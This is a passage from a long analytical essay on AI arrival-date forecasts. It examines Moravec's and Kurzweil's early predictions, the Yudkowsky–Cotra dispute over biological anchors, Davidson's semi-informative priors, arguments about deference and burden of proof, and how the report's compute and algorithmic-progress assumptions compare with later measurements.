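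He admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary. It also removes only late dates, which lowers the median. Another commenter found a median of about 35 years among forecasts made since 1994. The data therefore support a loose version of the law, in which people tend to say "a few decades". Some of that pattern probably comes from who makes predictions, since someone who expects AI in 300 years has little reason to publish a date.

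### Whether the early forecasts were bad

Karnofsky accepts that people usually say "a few decades", but he doubts that this counts against Cotra. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. Compared with that, he thinks a forecast of 2010 to 2020 looks impressive if AI arrives around 2060, and extremely good if it arrives between 2025 and 2040. But *Mind Children* gives a later forecast than the one he was defending, 2028 to 2038. That would be almost exactly right if AI came in 2030, but 22 to 32 years early if it came in 2060, which is harder to call impressive.

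Christiano made a related complaint about Yudkowsky's title, arguing that anyone who says a forecasting method has never worked should name an alternative that did better. His impression was that forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, replied that people can usefully recognise a bad method before they can describe a better one. Habryka's general point seems right, but "never works" is a claim about a track record, and Yudkowsky offers no other forecaster's record for comparison.

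In the 1970s, Moravec disagreed with his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, about what human-level AI required. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, while Moravec estimated that the computers were about a million times too slow. The success of deep learning, which needed enormous increases in computation, is strong evidence for Moravec's belief that computation was a bottleneck, but much weaker evidence for his estimate of the brain's speed.

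Kurzweil and Legg predicted dates in the late 2020s, which now fall within the range of current forecasts. If AI arrives in 2029, the date alone will not show whether Kurzweil's calculation improved his prediction, because somebody who ignored biology and said "thirty years" in 1999 would have picked the same year.

The intermediate steps are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. In 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do about 8×10¹³ operations per second at standard precision, which nearly matched Moravec's figure for a brain but was only about 1/240 of Kurzweil's. Companies built the models that made late-2020s dates look plausible by filling data centres with expensive chips. If Kurzweil turns out to be right about the date, it will be partly because this spending made up for hardware that fell short of his forecast.

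Moravec's ladder of animal abilities was a less accurate guide. He expected person-sized robots with roughly a lizard's intelligence to be dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010. In *The Universal Robot*, an early-1990s paper for NASA, he expected machines to master perception and movement first and to reason like people only in the 2030s. Instead, language models were solving hard mathematics problems while household robots still struggled with chores.

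### What past failures can establish

Until human-level AI exists, any forecast of its arrival date either has failed or is still open. The failed forecasts show that some people expected AI too soon, but the record can't yet include any successes, however good the forecasters' methods were.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Vinge cites Moravec's *Mind Children* for the hardware trend behind his forecast, and Yudkowsky read the book at twelve. Legg has said he formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. If all these people shared one mistake, it should count as roughly one error.

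The effect of counting it once is easy to calculate. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from even odds, puts the chance that the next attempt fails after n straight failures at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Four independent failures would make it 83%, but a single failure makes it only 67%. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found a similar shortage of separate cases in the wider field. The clearest period of exaggerated hopes for human-level AI ran from 1956 to 1973, whereas the boom of the early 1980s mostly concerned narrow commercial programs. Most of Armstrong and Sotala's failed predictions also predate the slump that followed that boom.

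Yudkowsky recognises part of this when he tells the anonymous poster that earlier failures justify scepticism, but that a good argument could overcome it. His case against Cotra depends on showing that she repeated Moravec's mistake. This can't be shown from the historical record, so he has to rely on the argument about how brains and machines use computation.

The record also fits badly with his view that her date is too late. All the failed predictions so far gave dates that were too early, and people usually cite them against short timelines. For example, the recent *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* lists the failed predictions of well-known forecasters among its reasons for scepticism.

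## Whether being unsure should push the date later

Someone who finds all these arguments inconclusive may settle for a later date because it sounds more modest. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky gives this reasoning to a character called Chris Humbali, who keeps asking him what happens if he is wrong. Humbali points out that anyone who expects AI early has to put more probability on each of the coming years. He concludes that, to the extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his probability over more years, which would make his median later. Yudkowsky makes clear that Open Philanthropy never made this argument. He wrote the character after meeting someone who was puzzled, even offended, that Yudkowsky's own uncertainty did not move him towards the foundation's dates.

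### Entropy and the median

Humbali measures spread by entropy. If p is the probability that a forecast gives to each year, its entropy in bits is

H = sum over all years of p × log₂(1/p)

Entropy is high when the exact year would be hard to guess. A forecast that gives the same probability to each of N years has an entropy of log₂ N, so 16 equally likely years give 4 bits. These three forecasts show how entropy relates to the median:

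| Forecast | Entropy | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for each of the next 16 years | 4 bits | 8 years |
| Equal chances for each of the next 64 years | 6 bits | 32 years |
| 50% spread evenly over the next 4 years, 50% over the 64 years after that | 5 bits | 4 years |

A forecaster who comes to doubt the 16-year forecast could move to the 64-year one, as Humbali imagines she will. She could also move to the forecast in the last row, perhaps because she thinks present methods will either succeed almost at once or stall for decades. That move would raise the entropy of her forecast and make its median four years earlier.

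Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AI, so a person who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about as long again. This forecast has far more entropy than Humbali's, yet it gives about a 99% chance that AI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that he would call that 99% overconfident.

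He then claims that a median of thirty years, with the probability spread over a century, is about as uncertain as a forecast can be. A later median would mean that AI probably won't arrive within thirty years, an earlier one would mean that it probably will, and he finds both overconfident. But the same argument would support any median. If he had started by asking about the next ten years, a ten-year median would have seemed the only modest choice. Even odds can express ignorance about a single deadline, but not about every deadline at once.

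The choice of scale matters just as much. Suppose somebody knows only that AI will take between 1 and 10,000 years. If she treats every year as equally likely, her median is about 5,000 years and the chance of AI within ten years is about 0.1%. If she treats each tenfold range as equally likely (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, and so on), her median is 100 years and the chance within ten years is 25%. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, and she can't use entropy to choose between them because entropy depends on how she divides up the time.

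A forecaster who doubts her model should move towards what she would believe without it, which Humbali assumes is a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky sees that date as another guess, based on reasoning he has already rejected. He pushes his own dates back a little because events have tended to take longer than he expected. That correction is better founded than Humbali's because it is based on the direction of his past errors. He also accepts that the corrected dates could still be too early or too late.

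### Davidson's starting point

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to work out a defensible starting distribution. This Open Philanthropy report is the source of the foundation's other forecast for 2100, about 20%. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year the person hears how much labour and computation the field has used, and that nobody has yet built AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

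Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejects the result because the rule starts at even odds, so an observer using it in 1956 would have given a 50% chance of AGI within the first year.

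He therefore chooses the first year's chance by judgement. Call it 1/X. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower a person's hopes, the chance of success in the year after n failures is

1 ÷ (X + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. To find a better value, he places AGI in several groups of comparable cases. One contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and another contains developments that transformed work and society. He thinks these groups support an X between 100 and 1,000. With X = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%.

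In this model, decades of failure are only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. When X is 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. A person can get a very low probability of AGI by 2036 only if they expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Counting each year as one trial ignores the growth of the field, so Davidson also tries counting percentage increases in total research labour, or in the compute used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, which puts many more trials into the years before 2036. He also tests a later start, in 2000. His results for AGI by 2036 are as follows:

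| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research labour | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He then combined the versions, giving 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible. This gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

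If this is what ignorance looks like, doubt should indeed move forecasts later, and Cotra's as well as Yudkowsky's, since Davidson's median falls after 2100. Take a forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2036 but thinks there is one chance in four that her reasoning is worthless. If she falls back on Davidson's 8% in that case, her estimate becomes

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 8% = 39.5%

But Davidson meant his distribution as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence. If she reached 50% by starting from his 8% and adding what she knew about AI, mixing in the 8% again would count it twice. She should fall back on it only to the extent that she distrusts the evidence she added.

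A commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer about the model, also questions the starting point. The commenter thinks a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. Davidson would partly agree, since he says his model does not need AI research to be a literal series of independent trials. He uses the trials to generate a family of probability distributions. But the choice of X is still a judgement, and it affects the answer more than any other input.

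Another commenter, under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, starts from ignorance and gets a much earlier date. The commenter assumes that the number of people who think about AI timing keeps doubling until AI arrives. About half of all the people who ever think about it would then do so during the last doubling, so a typical one should expect AI within roughly one doubling period. If interest doubles every five years, the median is about five years away. This estimate depends mainly on the assumption that growth continues until AI arrives, which is not guaranteed.

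### Deferring to other people

After his argument from entropy fails, Humbali tells Yudkowsky to move towards what other people think. Yudkowsky asks whether this means the person in the street or everybody on Earth. Humbali means himself and the people he spends time with, especially those he instinctively regards as slightly higher in status than himself.

The answer can easily depend on which group one defers to. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, in which eight people drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, which puts the group's median at 2034. The superforecasters in Hadshar's analysis gave under 4% for transformative AI by 2070. Even allowing for the groups'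 different definitions, Cotra's date would have moved much earlier if she had deferred to Ord's colleagues and much later if she had deferred to the superforecasters.

Respected opinion can also change quickly. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recalled in January 2026 that short timelines had spread rapidly through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By the second half of 2025, people's forecasts were later than they had been before those models appeared. Anyone who had simply followed these forecasts would have changed their mind twice in a year without learning anything about AI themselves.

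Philosophers have studied what people should do when an equal disagrees with them. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Neither can use their own answer as evidence that the other slipped, because that relies on the disputed calculation. Each would need independent grounds for thinking the other is more likely to be wrong.

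Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), also thinks that people should give equal weight to their peers. He counts somebody as your peer on a question if, before hearing their answer, you would think the two of you equally likely to be right if you disagreed. But he argues that this rarely applies to disputes like the one over abortion, where the two sides disagree about so many connected questions that neither has much reason to see the other as a peer.

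Yudkowsky takes much the same position when he tells Humbali that "your existence alone is not an argument unto me". He says that he noticed at sixteen how important AGI would be, many years before most of the people who now argue with him. Elga's account gives him some support, because Yudkowsky and Cotra disagree about brains, about algorithms and about whether anyone can predict when AGI will arrive. Christensen's test is harder for him to pass, since he can't dismiss Cotra merely for trusting biological anchors. His early interest in AGI is independent evidence of good judgement, but his record on timing includes the failed forecast for 2020.

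People who favour deference sometimes cite a theorem from the economist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It applies to two people who start with the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on, the probabilities must be equal.

However, the theorem does not imply that forecasters who disagree should average their estimates. Suppose two forecasters both start from even odds on AI by 2040. One has evidence that favours it by 4 to 1, which takes her to 80%, and the other has independent evidence that favours it by 2 to 1, which takes him to 67%. When they learn each other's numbers, both should multiply the odds to get 8 to 1, or 89%, which is higher than either estimate. The theorem also assumes a shared starting point, which real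 forecasters don't have. Davidson alone found starting points from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

### The burden of proof

Karnofsky and Cotra both say they moved their forecasts later because a startling claim carries a burden of proof. This is why Karnofsky settled on about a 50% chance by 2060.

Courts can use a burden of proof because they have a default verdict, but forecasters have no default. Any probability a forecaster takes away from AI arriving before 2060 must go to AI arriving after 2060 or never arriving, which is also a claim about the future. Yudkowsky puts the burden on anyone who claims to predict a new feature of the distant future. On this view, a median of 2050 needs as much defending as a median of 2030.

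A startling claim starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence. But a forecaster should count that low probability only once. If her starting distribution already treats AI as unlikely to arrive soon, she shouldn't lower her final probability again because the idea sounds strange. Karnofsky could better defend his adjustment as a correction for the shortage of forecasts from people who expect little from AI.

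The burden can reverse when the question is what to do. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 if AI arrives by 2036. It is worth taking if

p × 20 > 1

or whenever the probability p is above 5%. Anyone who wants to skip the precaution then has to show that p is lower than that. Pointing out that nobody has proved AI is coming isn't enough. Karnofsky reasoned in a similar way about Open Philanthropy's work. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action".

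This works less well when each option suits a different date. Karnofsky remembers that many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and less effort on policy. Some also wanted the foundation to spend as fast as it could. He thinks following such advice would often have made the foundation's work worse, and he does not wish it had spent faster, even if AGI is now only a year away. A choice between quick research and slow policy work can depend on the actual probabilities, so a forecaster who lowers them to seem modest could mislead the people making the choice.

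### Institutional pressure and funding

Yudkowsky suspects that Open Philanthropy behaved a little like Humbali. In the December 2025 dispute, he called its staff earnest people who failed to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" out of their beliefs about timelines. He also claimed that those beliefs controlled grants. He said staff had stated in person that the foundation's view was represented by Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of AI catastrophe at about 5%, and had told him to expect the foundation to judge MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, on roughly those premises. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

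Most of the replies about funding disagreed with Yudkowsky. The researcher who defended compute-based forecasting agreed that a thirty-year median fairly summarized the foundation's view in about 2020. But he thought it had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people have more influence over AI that arrives soon and so tend to plan for that case anyway. Another commenter believed that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates or higher risks than Yudkowsky described, and cited a 2016 statement by Karnofsky. In it, Karnofsky said his belief in a better than 10% chance of AGI within twenty years was an important reason he prioritized AI. Karnofsky added that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

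Yudkowsky replied that researchers learn what a funder wants to hear, and that money given "just in case" tends to produce papers that do more harm than good. That may be true, but it differs from his original complaint that nobody with shorter timelines could direct the money. The recollections are fairly strong evidence against that complaint, although they come mostly from people with ties to the foundation, and nobody produced a breakdown of its grants.

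It is harder to tell whether pressure shaped the estimate itself. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018, given by roughly two people whom the foundation treated as senior AI advisers. They took short timelines seriously but wanted to keep this private, in case others heard that AI was important and joined in without hearing about the danger. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report estimated. This could mean that the foundation let its researchers disagree with the people around it, or that its published date was more conventional than its private ones. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser denied that the foundation had a single institutional view.

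A later report by Davidson estimated how AI might speed up its own development, and implied shorter timelines than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, but the foundation doesn't seem to have been waiting for such views to become respectable. An engineer who worked on the report said that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. Davidson had spent the intervening year adding features, collecting comments and checking the results.

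Yudkowsky also pointed to a contest in which the foundation invited people to change its mind about AI. He said that all the prize money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. He suspected that the superforecasters the foundation funded had sensed that it preferred such conclusions, and claimed that they gave AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A critic replied that the tournament report implied at least 5%. The critic added that forecasters trying to please the foundation would have predicted faster progress. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. Yudkowsky suggested that the foundation might secretly have wanted forecasts more cautious than its own, but granted that the superforecasters may simply have been bad at forecasting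 AI. If both agreeing and disagreeing with the foundation count as signs of pressure, neither is much evidence of it.

Documents would be more useful than memories. Dated versions of Cotra's spreadsheet could show whether she changed inputs after seeing a median she disliked. Private forecasts from before publication would show whether staff expected AI sooner than they said in public. One commenter wished that people with secret beliefs would publish hashes of them, which are short codes that hide what someone wrote but can later prove it. The best evidence on the funding claim would be a list of grants and rejected applications, with the reasons for each decision and the date by which each project would have needed to produce results.

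Because the spreadsheet is flexible, it is hard to tell from the final model how Cotra chose its inputs. Kokotajlo recalled adjusting each input to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

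## How the report's assumptions compare with what happened after 2020

Anyone can now check Cotra's inputs against measurements, except for the compute requirement, which nobody can observe until transformative AI exists. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares the other inputs with data from Epoch AI. He draws on John Crox, who used such data in 2025 to update a model that Davidson had built on Cotra's. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

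| Growth per year | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The forecast of 2.8 for physical compute is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and the appearance of 3.6 in both columns is a coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, so Alexander attributes the late date mostly to that input.

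Crox compares a forecast 2.5-fold increase with an observed 12-fold increase. He took the 2.5 from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. His observed figure is higher than Alexander's because he starts from Epoch AI's count of the FLOP in successive training runs, which rose four- to fivefold a year, and multiplies 4 by 3 to get 12. In place of that 4, Alexander uses 3.6, the product of separate estimates for spending, chip prices and the length of training runs.

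The growth rate in Cotra's own model drops in 2025, so neither 2.5 nor 3.6 describes the model well. Until then, spending doubles every six months and, with her forecasts for prices and algorithms, effective compute grows about 6.9-fold a year. Afterwards, spending doubles every two and a half years and effective compute grows about 2.3-fold a year.

### Spending and hardware

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 was somewhat high. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra had already become less sure of her figure in 2022, after a downturn hit technology companies. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was much less accurate, and Hadshar found that it was out of date by mid-2023.

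Cotra's spending forecast looks far too low for the years after 2025. Crox puts recent growth in spending at about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a $400 million training run in 2025 would become a $100 billion run in 2031, nine years before Cotra expected one. But Crox expects the pace to falter around 2030, when each new generation of models would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

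Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, which means 32% more FLOP per dollar each year. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 35%, though other choices of start and end year give up to 60%. But her starting price was too high, and in her 2022 update she concluded that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had priced, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental rate, and developers had learned to keep their chips busy about half the time instead of a third. At the growth rate she assumed after 2025, a tenfold error makes her forecast date nearly three years too late.

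Alexander says Cotra and Davidson ignored the length of training runs. Cotra's budget partly accounts for it, since she started from rental prices, and renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. A forecaster who counts only the chips a company owns has to account for run length separately. Longer runs cannot keep adding to training compute for many years. The superforecasters generally thought a run of more than a few months was unwise.

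Her forecast of training compute for 2025 was about right overall. At her original prices, $1 billion would buy 4×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-3, which used about 3×10²³ FLOP, gives 3×10²⁶ by 2025.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 used roughly 10²³ FLOP, and the median of Cotra's requirement distribution is around 10³⁵, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the time needed to cross the gap is

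years = 12 ÷ log₁₀ g

At 3.6-fold annual growth this takes 21.6 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 11.7. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives 8.3-fold growth (2.8 × 3.0) and shortens the time to about 13 years. Correcting only the estimate of physical compute shortens it to about 18 years. Counting from 2020, the algorithmic correction alone moves the date from about 2042 to 2033.

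This arithmetic supports Alexander's diagnosis, but it starts from 2042, a decade before Cotra's actual median. Much of the discrepancy comes from assuming constant growth, whereas growth in her model slows in 2025. The next table keeps her forecast of physical compute up to 2025, which was about right, and varies what happens afterwards. It applies each rate of algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards.

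| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in physical compute after 2025 | Effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.7× (Cotra's forecast) | 2047 |
| 3.0× | 1.7× (Cotra's forecast) | 2033 |
| 1.3× | 3.6× | 2037 |
| 3.0× | 3.6× | 2031 |

Faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward by fourteen years, and faster growth in physical compute brings it forward by ten. The report's assumption about algorithmic progress is still the larger error, but by a smaller margin than Alexander's averages suggest. The 2037 date is also implausibly early, because sustaining that growth in compute for twelve years would eventually require spending tens of trillions of dollars on one training run.

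Both calculations simplify by treating the requirement as a single number, although Cotra's distribution spans more than twenty orders of magnitude. They also apply one rate of algorithmic progress to every anchor and assume that this rate is known.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

In Hernandez and Brown's experiment, Cotra's main source, the computing needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the slow rate in the data accounts for the rest.

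Alexander explains the slow rate by saying that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Researchers after 2012 were trying to build classifiers much better than AlexNet, and many of their ideas did little for one that only had to equal it. Hernandez and Brown also found a much faster rate for a harder problem. A 2017 transformer could match a 2014 system at translating English into French with 61 times less compute, an improvement of almost fourfold a year. If Cotra had started from translation instead of images, she could have made the same cautious adjustment and still ended up near the rate that Alexander now treats as correct.

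Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from published results instead of retraining old models. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's loss, its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D. They then fitted a scaling law of the form

L = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

in which L is the loss and each parameter and each piece of data counts for more every year, by a constant percentage. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This is the source of the familiar figure of threefold a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023 it implies a gain of about 22,000 times, though nowhere in their data did they directly observe even 10,000.

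Fits of this kind can be badly wrong if laboratories with better algorithms also make different choices about scale. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a company with unusually good algorithms might need less data than its rivals to release the best model. More data would then seem to help less than it really does, and the fit would attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, which measures how much more data helps, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first guess, Whitfill says, this could mean that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress ninefold.

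Dividing the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain by nine reduces the gain to 1.13-fold a year, which is slower than Cotra assumed. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because the companies with the most data may also have the best algorithms. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year and got fitted rates of 93% and 16.5%. Ho and colleagues attributed their low β to the scale of the models in their dataset.

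Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability and then looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. Its main estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold a year, and its direct observations centre on tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In that review, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 study, his guess includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

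The observed 3.0 in Alexander's comparison is therefore very uncertain. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, twofold annual algorithmic progress would close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 14 years, and tenfold annual progress would close it in under 8. Fiftyfold annual progress since 2020 would have closed it in 2025. Nobody had transformative AI in 2025, so anyone who accepts the highest estimates must also reject the median requirement.

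### Gains that depend on scale

All of this assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before 2017, and removed later improvements from the transformers one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and the saving hardly changed with scale. But the transformer itself was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a higher level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach.

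Different scaling exponents would produce this pattern. Suppose the old method's loss falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ as compute C rises, and the new method's falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C raised to the power a/b. The saving therefore grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b were three quarters, for example, the saving would grow tenfold whenever C grew 10,000-fold. Somebody who keeps buying compute therefore keeps gaining from the old discovery, without needing a new one.

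Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs and attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 finding on how to balance parameters against data, added 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted added about 2.6-fold. Together these make about 3,400-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Their experiments were so much smaller than the runs they describe that they had to extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot.

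This makes it a problem to use the historical rate in Cotra's model, because she estimates the compute required with 2020 methods. Those methods already include the transformer, so the largest gain in the record came before her forecast began. The measured rate also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of growing mixture-of-experts models that show algorithmic progress of 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary transformers, because their advantage over transformers stays at twofold.

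Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used a baseline much closer to Cotra's. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, well below the product of the two separate reductions. That is 1.57-fold a year, and at that rate Cotra's model, with her own forecast for physical compute, reaches 10³⁵ FLOP around 2042.

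Companies at the frontier have probably gained more than the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured. Patel and Han tested small models on fairly easy questions and left out synthetic data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and all post-training. Many recent recipes also exist mainly to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear at 10¹⁹ FLOP. But their experiment is the most direct measurement of the period Cotra was forecasting, and its result is closer to her 1.3-fold a year than to the threefold rate Alexander uses.

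If most of the gain comes from data, the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters use the term for whatever gain remains after they account for compute. The distinction affects the future rate of progress, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the internet, and filtering a fixed stock of text can produce only limited gains.

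### Old methods against GPT-2

In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky challenged Cotra's assumption that the compute requirement halves every two or three years. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, about two years after the transformer. At Cotra's rate, somebody using the methods of early 2017 should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute.

The evidence strongly supports his view. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute, and that this advantage grows with scale. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate is lower, at 7.2-fold with a range of 3.3 to 46, but even the low end is above two. Nobody seems to have run the actual experiment. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than these figures suggest.

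However, the period Yudkowsky chose contains the largest known jump, the transformer. Without it, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues count between 2017 and 2023 come to about tenfold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year, which is not far from Cotra's figure. A smooth rate therefore fits ordinary years fairly well but is badly wrong for the exceptional one. Forecasting the average over thirty years would require knowing how often such jumps occur, which a single example can't show.

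### Davidson's model and its new date

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy keeps Cotra's framework and adds a feedback loop. As AI takes over part of the work of designing chips and algorithms, both improve faster, and the growing economic value of AI attracts more spending. The model tracks effective compute as it grows from the level needed for AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the level needed for AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second level is four orders of magnitude higher than the first, though he found anything from one to eight plausible.

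Crossing that gap would take eight years at half an order of magnitude a year. Accounting for bottlenecks more carefully lengthens this to about twelve years, and help from AI then shortens it to about five. Using the same requirement distribution as Cotra's model, Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 for AGI, compared with 2053 for hers. The feedback loop, a higher limit on spending, and the possibility of using very large amounts of compute to run the finished models all contributed to this difference.

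Alexander writes that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into this model and got 2030, but Crox made two changes. Correcting the growth rates moved full automation from 2040, the date in the interactive version, to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2×10³² alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox settled on an average of 2030 after allowing for slower growth in some scenarios.

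Crox based the new requirement on how much AI research AI could already automate, not on biology. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's model to work out how much more effective compute full automation would take. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. In his aggressive scenario, which starts from 10%, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, which is now close.

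About half of Crox's revision came from replacing the requirement, the part of the model that Yudkowsky had attacked, which weakens Alexander's claim that one bad input explains the late forecast. The problem could also affect Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, because both took their requirements from Cotra's method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

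### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra had moved her own median for transformative AI to about 2040 in August 2022, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons also concerned the requirement. She had earlier pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientists, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon build others that automated the rest of science.

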